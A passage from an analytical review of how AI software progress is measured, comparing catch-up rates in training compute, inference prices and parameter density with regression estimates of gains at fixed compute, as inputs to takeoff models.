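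Eth and Davidson rely mainly on an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition. It compares the growth of training efficiency with the number of researchers publishing in the field and gives an r of about 1.4, with wide uncertainty. They say this differs from the r in their example of AI researchers and papers, because that r is about how efficiently AI systems run. They treat a value above 1 as a rough sign that a software intelligence explosion is likely, and call for more research on how training and running efficiency are related.

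Davidson and Houlden start from the same 1.4 and, after a series of corrections, reach a median of 1.2. Two of the corrections are meant to convert one measure into the other.

They double r because a company can use better training efficiency to build a more capable model. They judge, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, that doubling effective training compute is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. But they assume that a doubling of training efficiency in past data would also double effective compute at the frontier, which is true if the scaling curves are parallel. Doubling r is too small a correction if gains grow with scale, and too large if the data include gains that don't reach the frontier.

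Davidson and Houlden also multiply r by 9/16 because their scenario holds hardware fixed. In the past, researchers kept getting bigger machines and could pick the easy discoveries at each new scale. To remove this effect, they replace Epoch AI's 9-month doubling time for image recognition with OpenAI's 16-month one, which holds capability fixed. The reason for the correction is sound, but the ratio is a weak basis for it. The two estimates use different methods and cover different years, so scale may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's estimate also tracks the compute needed to match a 2012 capability, which falls as methods improve, whereas a company with a fixed stock of chips would keep training at the largest scale its chips allowed.

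The initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's model is the factor by which full automation of AI research raises the pace of software progress. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't depend on how progress is measured, but the model applies it to a recent rate of progress, which does. They start from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to include improvements made after pretraining, and then to three months to express it in copies. They describe the six-month figure as the doubling time for the training compute needed to reach some capability level, so the starting rate is also a fixed-capability figure, converted into copies.

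Their distance to the limits of software also combines the two measures. They measure the gap between the first AI able to automate AI research and human learning by comparing the training compute of two systems of roughly equal ability, which gives a saving at fixed capability. They say the remaining gap, between human learning and the limits, refers to more capability at fixed training compute. Adding the two gaps makes sense only if a tenfold saving of either kind is worth the same.

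The AI Futures Model's developers write that Davidson and Houlden focus mainly on how much more efficiently AI systems reach the same performance, and then adjust upward for new capabilities. The developers accept that this adjustment brings the method closer to their own, but they consider research taste a more natural unit than parallel workers. Their criticism fits the feedback in their own model well, but it is weaker if most of the acceleration comes from running more copies.

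Whitfill and colleagues come closest to measuring what their equation needs. They chose Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 partly because distillation and changes in data quality play little role within each family. This limits bias from those factors in the slope, but not in the time-horizon trend, which comes from a much wider set of models.

### Catch-up rates as a stand-in

The practical argument for using catch-up data is that they exist, whereas nobody has run the experiment that would measure the fixed-compute gain directly.

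The two measures are also mathematically equal at any one moment and point on the scaling curve. If new methods add v points a year at some amount of compute, and ten times more compute adds k points there, the compute needed for that capability is falling by a factor of 10^(v/k) a year. This holds even if the curves aren't parallel. Suppose the old recipe changes smoothly into the steeper one over a year. At 10²⁵ FLOP, both measures would start the year at 16× a year and end it at 10×, as the slope rises from 10 points to 12 per tenfold increase in compute. The measures disagree in practice because catch-up studies measure progress at a lower point on the curve and compare models released years apart.

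A takeoff model could use a catch-up rate for a capability that the best models have only just reached. Rates for older capabilities are usable to the extent that the curves are parallel. Whitfill and colleagues find similar slopes in their two model families, which is some evidence that the curves are parallel. But both families came out in 2024 and use similar designs, so the comparison can't show whether slopes changed over the previous decade. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from applying a few scale-dependent changes at larger scales, a possibility that earlier estimates mostly ignored.

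Gains that grow with scale make the catch-up rate for an old capability underestimate progress at the frontier, while distillation and inefficiently trained first models make it overestimate that progress. A modeller therefore can't treat the rate as an upper or lower bound without knowing which effect is larger.

Choosing a recent capability reduces the problem of scale but can worsen the problem of distillation, since a newly released frontier model is also the best available teacher. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a set of forecasting notes on LessWrong, estimates efficiency gains from successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The author found no mention of distillation in the papers and blog posts for Qwen 1 to 2.5, and did not use Qwen 3, whose developers do mention it, but still warns that distillation may have inflated the result.

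## Observed falls in the compute and price of an old capability

Catch-up rates can be measured using only existing models, so researchers have estimated them by training compute, by the price of using a model, and by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) needed for a given score. Overall estimates range from about 3× to 60× a year. For single capability levels, estimates from the studies' main analyses range from under 2× to 30,000×.

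### A line through the cheapest models

Most of these studies use the same procedure:

1. Choose a score on some capability scale.
2. List the models that reach or exceed that score in order of release. Keep each one that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list.
3. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for the models that remain, and fit a straight line.

If the line falls by s powers of ten a year, the compute needed for that score falls by a factor of 10^s a year.

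In one example, Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about 7.5 months later and scored higher. The older model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and Scher added 10% for the later stages of training, which gives 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The newer model took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute therefore fell 11-fold, or 1.04 powers of ten, in 0.625 years, so s is 1.67 and the rate is about 47× a year.

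The procedure keeps only models with record-low compute, so a compute estimate that is much too low distorts the trend, while one that is too high usually drops out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models.

### Scher's estimates of 16× and 60×

Scher's December 2025 study covers models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, and the main analysis uses only those that Epoch AI labels "confident" or "likely". The capability scores come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. Scher set a threshold at every fifth point on the index and fitted a separate line for each threshold.

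| Score of at least | Period covered by the line | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6 | 16× |
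| 45 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | 6× |

The median slope is 1.21 powers of ten a year, or 16×. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, choosing the weights by judgement and giving zero weight to thresholds of 50 and above. That mean is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×.

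The 45-point threshold accounts for much of the difference. Its line covers less than seven months, during which the fitted compute requirement fell about 330-fold. At that rate, the requirement would fall 30,000-fold in a full year. Without this threshold, the weighted mean would be about 25× and the median would still be 16×.

A one-off distortion affects the yearly rate more when the period measured is short. Suppose the first model to reach a score used three times as much compute as it needed, and someone calculates the rate from the first and last models. The excess compute inflates the yearly rate by a factor of 1.6 if the models are 29 months apart, and by a factor of 7 if they are 6.7 months apart.

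For the low thresholds, the problem is that the relevant weaker models lack either a score or a compute estimate. As a result, GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. Reaching a score of 5 surely took much less compute than GPT-4 used, so the line for that threshold starts too high.

To see how much single models mattered, Scher recalculated each slope with one model left out at a time. At the 10-point threshold, the slope ranged from 0.06 to 7 powers of ten a year, so the 70× in the table means very little. At the other eight thresholds with more than two models, the slope never fell below 0.89, or about 8× a year. Overall rates were mostly between 10× and 100× a year when Scher included models with less certain compute estimates or used only those with the most certain ones.

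Scher's own best guess is a catch-up rate of about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. This is lower than the headline figure and also takes earlier work into account, such as the 2024 estimate of about 3× a year for pretraining and the median of about 10× that Ho and colleagues got from a similar calculation.

A 2026 comparison is compatible with that view. According to BestHub's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus*, Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, matches the company's 2025 model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute.

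### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, first argued in a comment that Scher's results depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Removing both models cut the weighted mean from 57× to 44× but left the median unchanged. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the drop in the mean was big given that it was probably due to one model, Grok 3.

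Shah also took the spread of the results as a sign that the method was unreliable. Estimates from single thresholds ranged from 1.15× to more than 10¹⁶× a year, depending on which models Scher included. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number, but replied that even the lower results were mostly above 3×. The data seem to be good evidence for a catch-up rate well above 3× a year, but weak evidence for 60× rather than 16×. Shah came to agree that 3× was too low for catch-up.

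Shah's other objections apply to any catch-up study that relies on benchmarks. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and over time test questions leak into training data. Both can raise later models' scores more than their general ability. A small recent model may pass a threshold it wouldn't otherwise have reached, which makes the required compute appear to fall faster than it did. Scher called these important limitations, but neither Scher nor Shah estimated the size of the effect.

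The choice of benchmarks can favour recent models even without cheating or leaks. The index Scher used gave a lot of weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, and hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023. Scher defends the choice by arguing that people care about what models can do now. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 against measuring all past models with one set of benchmarks, because developers work on each benchmark until models master it, then move on to the next.

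The objection about reasoning models is harder to settle. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more compute per answer. Scher scored such models at their highest reasoning setting but counted only training compute. Shah argued that a catch-up rate is meant to track the cost of getting some benefit. Training compute used to be a good proxy for that cost, but it is a worse one for reasoning models.

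Scher replied that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, just as the Transformer was. Scher also considered the cost of generating answers too small to matter for many risks, citing a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah thought today's economically useful tasks were a better guide, and cost matters for those.

The two Qwen models show how large the effect can be. To answer all the questions in the index, Qwen2.5-72B produced 8.5 million tokens, at a cost of about $3.40. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced about 60 million, at a cost Scher puts at around $38. The newer model cost 11 times as much to use, even though it took one-eleventh of the compute to train. Scher also found that the base versions of the two models, before reasoning training, were about equally capable, so longer answers don't explain the saving in training compute in this case.

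The right measure depends on what the rate is for. Scher's measure suits estimates of who can afford to train a model with some dangerous capability, but an estimate of how many AI workers a company can run has to include the compute they use while working.

### The forecast for September 2026

On 29 September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than any earlier model had needed to reach that level. Scher and Shah each predicted the least training compute any model would have used to reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026.

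| | Central forecast | Implied fall in one year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 20× | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 13× | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ |

The forecasts are much closer together than one would expect from the argument. For the reasons above, Shah expected this target to overstate true catch-up progress, and so forecast a faster fall than Shah's own view of software progress implies.

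Nobody can settle the forecast in its original terms, because the scale changed. Artificial Analysis replaced three of the ten benchmarks in January 2026 and revised the index several more times before the deadline. VentureBeat reported that the best models scored 73 on the old version and no more than 50 on the new one. Although DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp hadn't changed, its score fell from 65.9 to 32.9, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, and LLMBase later listed it at 25.4.

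Taken literally, a score of 65 was now higher than that of the top model, Claude Opus 5, which scored 63 in early August 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The September revision lowered scores again. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 45 in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B* but 31 in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs Qwen3.5 9B*, which used the newer version.

A fairer test is to look for later models that match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on a common scale. One candidate is Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a much smaller model released within five months of it, in February 2026. Both models score 144 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*; Epoch AI, *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*). On the January version of the Artificial Analysis index, the Alibaba model scored 37, according to an April post by Artificial Analysis (2026), compared with 32.9 for the DeepSeek model.

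The compute used to train Qwen3.5 35B-A3B depends on the amount of training data. The model uses 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so training takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Training compute would match Scher's central forecast at about 11 trillion tokens and Shah's at about 17 trillion, both less than the 18 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen2.5. It would exceed the top of Shah's interval only above 56 trillion tokens, and the top of Scher's only above 106 trillion.

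If Alibaba used the same compute as for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is about the same size, the total would be 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4.9× less than DeepSeek needed. That reduction is inside both intervals and above both central forecasts, but it came only five months into the year. The yearly rate was about 5× if nobody did better by September, or nearly 50× if the fall continued at the same pace. Both intervals probably held, but this comparison can't show whose central forecast was closer.

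### Falling prices

Companies publish model prices much more often than training compute, so price studies have more data. These studies measure the cost of using a model of a given capability rather than the compute needed to train it.

In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the three-step procedure to the price per million tokens, using six benchmarks. Their thresholds were the successive record scores on each benchmark. These are the models on the line for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions:

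| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | Dec 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year. The actual prices fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. The line is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. With so few data points, the estimated rate can depend as much on how the line is fitted as on the prices themselves.

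Across all benchmarks and thresholds, the price fell by 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. The 900× rate is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond and is based on four models released within seven months. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, is the last and cheapest model in nine of the 21 trends. If it did better on benchmarks than in real use, all nine trends would be too steep. Epoch AI warns that developers may overfit models to benchmarks, and says they seem to have used knowledge of benchmarks to guide training more often since 2024.

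Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found much slower falls. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used. For each benchmark, they fitted an equation relating cost to score and date. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025, and their main sample excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on AIME competition mathematics problems. On a software engineering benchmark, they estimated a 4.7-fold annual fall, but they had only 13 data points, and the 90% interval ran from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

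They say their rates are lower than Epoch AI's because they account for the number of tokens used, leave out early years that may have been unusual, and have many more models per benchmark. Leaving out the early years probably doesn't explain the gap, since Epoch AI's median rate rose from 50× to 200× a year when it dropped its data from before 2024. Token counts explain some of the gap, but in the six cases Epoch AI checked, the largest difference was between 400× a year for token prices and 200× a year for the cost of running the benchmark.

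Another reason may be that a single equation averages over all levels of capability. When Gundlach and colleagues split GPQA Diamond into score ranges, costs fell by 31× a year in the highest range and 1.7× in the lowest. Epoch AI's thresholds are record scores, where prices tend to fall fastest because the model that sets a record is usually expensive.

The cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose instead, by 3× to 18× a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. Some of the progress at the frontier therefore came from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost fixed. Holding it fixed made much less difference for mathematics and software engineering.

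*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, March 2026) reports price declines that look slow by comparison. Token prices fell about 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, or about 2.9× a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, which is 1.9× and 1.6× a year. But an economy model of 2026 is far more capable than one of 2023. Trends within a price tier don't hold capability fixed, so these figures are too low to use as catch-up rates.

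### From a price fall to a software gain

The price of an answer is a product of four things:

price = tokens × operations per token × hardware cost per operation × markup.

Software can reduce the first two. To find the software gain, a researcher divides the fall in price by the fall in hardware costs and by the fall in markups.

A study that starts from token prices has to correct for the number of tokens used. In Epoch AI's example, the token price fell by 400× a year and the cost of running the benchmark by 200×, so models used twice as many tokens each year. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes an Epoch AI comparison on university-level mathematics problems in which token use fell instead. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score in December. That is 8.6 times fewer tokens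 in eight months, but the saving in compute could be larger or smaller because the two models may differ in operations per token.

To remove markups, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition between providers should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The team then removed the effect of hardware costs, which they estimated fall 30% a year. A 30% fall leaves 70% of the cost, so they divided the factor by which prices fall each year by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

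| Yearly fall at a given score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Share due to lower markups | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Share due to cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Software gain | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The two software figures agree well, but their 90% intervals are wide, at 1.5× to 6.8× for GPQA Diamond and 1.4× to 7.9× for AIME. The hardware step is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis whose title gives the improvement in performance per dollar as about 30% a year. Using a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.43 would raise the GPQA Diamond figure to 3.5×.

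The choice of models matters more. If the sample includes all open-weight models, instead of only those that improved on score or cost, the hardware-corrected GPQA Diamond figure is 0.85×, which would mean that software got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers also optimise for other things, such as speed. The best available models are the relevant ones for a catch-up rate, but the 3× figure depends heavily on selecting them.

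Even open-weight prices can be a poor guide to compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token and Qwen2.5-72B uses 72 billion, so the newer model needs about 24 times fewer operations per token. It generated seven times as many tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, so it used about 3.4 times less compute in total. Yet by Scher's figures it cost 11 times more, because providers charged more per token for the smaller model. Providers have costs besides operations, but those are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

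Scher treated the price evidence as a small reason to favour lower catch-up rates. The 3× and 16× figures may conflict less than they seem to, because the first is for running models and the second is for training them. In Eth and Davidson's example of a method that shrinks models, the training gain is the square of the running gain, so a running gain of 3.2× would correspond to a training gain of about 10×. This is only a rough guide, because developers often train small models on much more data than the example assumes.

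### Parameters per capability

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured catch-up by model size. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters,

where the effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need for the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

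Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve for how loss depends on size and training data. These models were too weak for meaningful benchmark scores, so they fitted a second curve to stronger open models to convert loss into a score. They then worked backwards through both curves to estimate density from the scores of 29 open base models on five benchmarks. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly 12× a year. For example, MiniCPM-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters. According to BestHub, the later journal version gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or 11× a year.

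Density tracks the compute needed to run a model more closely than the compute needed to train it. If a developer halves the number of parameters, doubles the number of training tokens and gets the same score, density doubles but training compute stays the same. The effective size assumes a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so the density of any model trained on more data reflects extra compute as well as better software. The reference curve also has to be extrapolated far beyond the largest model used to fit it. Xiao and colleagues report that pruned and distilled models usually had a lower density than the originals, which is evidence against the idea that compression explains the trend.

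The trend doesn't hold for every kind of capability. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on about 1,300 factual questions, such as when institutions were founded and which fields little-known computer scientists work in. A model can't work out the answers by reasoning, so it has to store them, and earlier studies suggest that models store only about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Among 100 open models of known date and size, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li calculates that the density trend predicts a rise of 1.3 points a month.

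This is better seen as evidence that the density law has a limited scope, though Li calls it a falsification. Li accepts that reasoning and similar skills fit into fewer parameters over time, and four of the five benchmarks behind the density trend test reasoning, mathematics or coding. The number of parameters needed to recall rare facts has hardly fallen. A small model could therefore match an older, larger one in mathematics and still be far worse at answering questions about rare facts, unless it can look them up.

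## Statistical estimates of the gain at fixed compute

Each of Scher's lines through the cheapest models uses only a few models and tracks a capability that frontier models have already passed. Researchers usually estimate the gain from better software at fixed compute by fitting one equation to the compute, release dates and scores of a larger set of models.

### How a regression divides the credit

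Economists measure productivity growth as the part of output growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers usually measure software progress in the same way, as the rise in capability that extra training compute can't explain. The estimate therefore depends on how much of the rise they attribute to compute, which depends on the slope k of the scaling curve.

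Suppose the best models gain 10 points a year while their training compute grows 4× a year, or 0.6 powers of ten. If ten times more compute is worth 10 points, compute explains 6 of the 10 points. Software explains the other 4, which are worth as much as 2.5× more compute. If ten times more compute is worth only 5 points, compute explains 3 points and software 7, and those 7 points are worth 25× more compute. In general,

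yearly software factor = 10^(yearly gain in points / k) / yearly growth factor of compute.

Halving the slope raised the estimate tenfold, because with a flatter curve software accounts for more of the points and each point corresponds to more compute.

If every developer had increased its compute on the same schedule, both slopes would fit the data perfectly. Researchers can tell which slope is right only from models that depart from the schedule, such as small recent ones. They then have to assume that small and large models from the same year have equally good software, or correct for any difference.

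The researcher also has to assume that old and new software have the same slope. Cunningham and colleagues think the usual equation is misspecified because past progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. They describe an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only while developers have enough training compute to use them. In that case, data from years of fast compute growth could show steady software gains, but the gains would end soon after compute stopped growing.

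### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The team behind *Algorithmic progress in language models* collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they had the loss on a standard collection of text, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They started from a known scaling law,

L = P/N^p + Q/D^q,

where P, Q, p and q are constants. The first term is the error that comes from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little data. They then assumed that better software acts like a bigger model and more data. After t years, N parameters do the work of N·e^(nt) parameters, and D tokens do the work of D·e^(dt) tokens. Training takes about 6ND operations, so software multiplies effective compute by e^(n+d) each year.

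The March 2024 preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8× a year (1.8× to 5.3×). The later conference version also gives about 8 months, but its interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. This wider interval pools results from many versions of the equation. The team's preferred version alone gives 6.1 months, or 3.9× a year.

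The equation assumes that after t years, software has multiplied effective compute by the same factor, e^((n+d)t), for every run and every target. The two measures of software progress, the compute saving and the converted gain at fixed compute, are therefore always equal, so the equation could not have shown any difference between them from 2012 to 2023.

The team also tried three versions in which the exponents p and q could vary, including over time. These predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred version, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation compared with 91%. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether the scaling curves stayed parallel or changed slope.

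The choice of equation also affects the study's estimate of the gain from the Transformer. The team assumed that switching to a Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. They estimated that the switch was worth 8.4× more compute at 10²² FLOP and 9.6× at 10²⁵. The gain barely changes with scale, but this is due to the assumption as much as to the data.

The study's central rate, extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000× gain from software. The team says it did not observe gains of even 10,000× anywhere in its data and warns that the extrapolation ignores scale dependence. In training experiments, Gundlach and colleagues measured a total gain of only about 8× over LSTMs at the performance of a 10¹⁵ FLOP Transformer. Both figures can be right if most of the gain appears only in large runs, but then a single yearly rate doesn't describe small or large runs well.

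*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds a takeoff model that uses rates from this literature only for AI systems' efficiency on a fixed set of tasks. It estimates capability growth separately, using METR's time horizons.

### Differences between developers

The 2024 equation also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is hard to believe. Random differences between developers would only add noise, but the differences probably aren't random, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

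If developers with better software also use more data, the regression attributes gains from software to data, so it overestimates the slope and underestimates software progress. It can also overestimate software progress. A company with much better algorithms might release the leading model after a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a bigger one, while a weaker rival compensates with scale, which makes extra data look less useful than it is.

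Whitfill tested the size of the effect by simulating losses, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

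Some evidence suggests that the bias makes progress look too fast. In experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, the exponent on data, q, is about 0.37, but the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The study calculates the rate of data-efficiency progress by dividing a time trend by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If the whole rate were corrected by this factor, a halving time of 8 months would become 6 years.

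Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and the 2024 study attributes its low exponent to the scale of the models in its data. A halving time of 6 years would also be hard to reconcile with the estimates below, whose slopes are derived in other ways. But the criticism of the assumption itself is sound. Anson Ho, one of the 2024 study's lead authors, has since called the assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

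### Slopes from single model families

One way to avoid this bias is to measure the slope only among models built with the same algorithms and data, so that differences in capability should come from compute. Ho and colleagues did this in their 2025 benchmark study, using three generations of Meta's Llama models with four model sizes in each generation.

Averaging the three slopes gives k = 0.168 capability units for each unit of ln F, where F is training compute. Every model then has an intercept b = C − k · ln F, where C is its capability. Among the models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 units a year, which is the gain at fixed compute. This yearly gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

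The choice of Llama generation makes a large difference:

| Family that supplies the slope | k | Gain at fixed compute, units a year | Converted into compute, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The general formula above, with natural logarithms in place of powers of ten, explains most of the difference. The best models gained 0.55 units a year while compute grew roughly 4.5×, so the formula gives 3.5× a year with a slope of 0.20 and 22× with a slope of 0.12.

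They also tried several other methods on the same data:

- Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of those with the highest capability, gave 9× a year. These models use compute most efficiently, but they aren't always the most capable.
- Taking the slope from all models with a compute estimate gave 2.7× for the capability frontier. This slope is probably too steep, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, and the line credits all of the improvement to compute.
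- A single regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Compute and date rise together in the data, so the regression has trouble separating them.

In capability units, the estimates in the table and from the last two methods range only from 0.21 to 0.40 a year. Converted into compute, they range from 2.7× to 20×. The data therefore constrain the number of points software adds at fixed compute better than the equivalent amount of compute. The gain in points is still uncertain, since the interval for the capability frontier with the all-model slope runs from 0.02 to 0.41.

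Ho and colleagues also estimated both measures directly, without assuming a slope. For the fixed-capability measure, they grouped models into narrow ranges of capability and tracked how fast the compute of the most efficient ones fell. The median fall was 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 400×. For the fixed-compute measure, they grouped models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a given level and tracked how fast the capability of the best ones rose. The median gain was 0.4 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 1.6.

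With a slope of k = 0.168, a gain of 0.4 units is equivalent to 11× more compute, so the two medians agree almost exactly. This agreement is encouraging but fragile, because the same gain would be equivalent to 7× more compute with a slope of 0.20 and 28× with a slope of 0.12. Many of the groups also share models.

The direct estimates can't show whether gains depend on scale. The rise was fastest at about 10²³ FLOP, at 1.6 units a year. It was only 0.2 to 0.4 units a year at budgets of around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 1.2 at the two largest budgets, near 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though the estimates for those two use only three models each.

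### The effect of distilled models

Distilled models can distort both the intercept and the slope of these regressions. The regressions leave out the teacher's compute, so a distilled model has a high intercept, b, and looks like evidence of better software at every scale.

If the small models in a family learned from the largest one, they score higher than their own compute would explain. This makes the line through the family too flat and the estimate of software progress too high. In the formula, lowering the slope k from 0.18 to 0.15 raises the yearly rate from 4.7× to 8.7×, even though nothing has changed at the frontier.

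When Ho and colleagues added distilled models back to their data, their central estimate fell from 6× to 5× a year. The change was small partly because they focused on models that set capability records, and few of those are likely to be small distilled models. The effect could be larger in a study that tracked the most efficient models of every size.

It isn't always clear which models to exclude as distilled. Ho and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 only in the version of their analysis that includes distilled models, whereas Whitfill and colleagues treated the same family as largely free of distillation.

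### Time horizons and a matched pair

Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5× a year also depends on slopes within model families, but it uses METR's time horizons instead of an index of benchmark scores. Across Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they found that 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Developers would have needed about 14× more compute each year to produce that growth through scale alone. Actual compute grew by roughly 4× a year, which leaves about 3.5× for software.

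Their 95% interval runs from about 2× to 37× a year. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in slope. With the other inputs unchanged, a response of 0.40% would give 5× a year and one of 0.50% would give 2.8×.

Models in the same family may also differ in how efficiently they use compute. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, whereas developers normally give larger models more data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. This improved the fit, but the time horizon still rose a little more slowly with compute at the top of the range. If returns to compute diminish there, a given rise in the time horizon at the frontier represents more software progress than their estimate suggests.

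An advantage of this study over the 2024 one is that time horizons include gains made after pretraining. But METR measured only the Llama models directly, and less carefully than usual. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen time horizons from benchmark scores.

Epoch AI's newsletter gives a simpler comparison that holds compute fixed without a regression across developers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. To convert the difference into compute, Epoch AI used the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. It estimated that the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2 to 5 each year, or by roughly 30 to 3,000 over five years.

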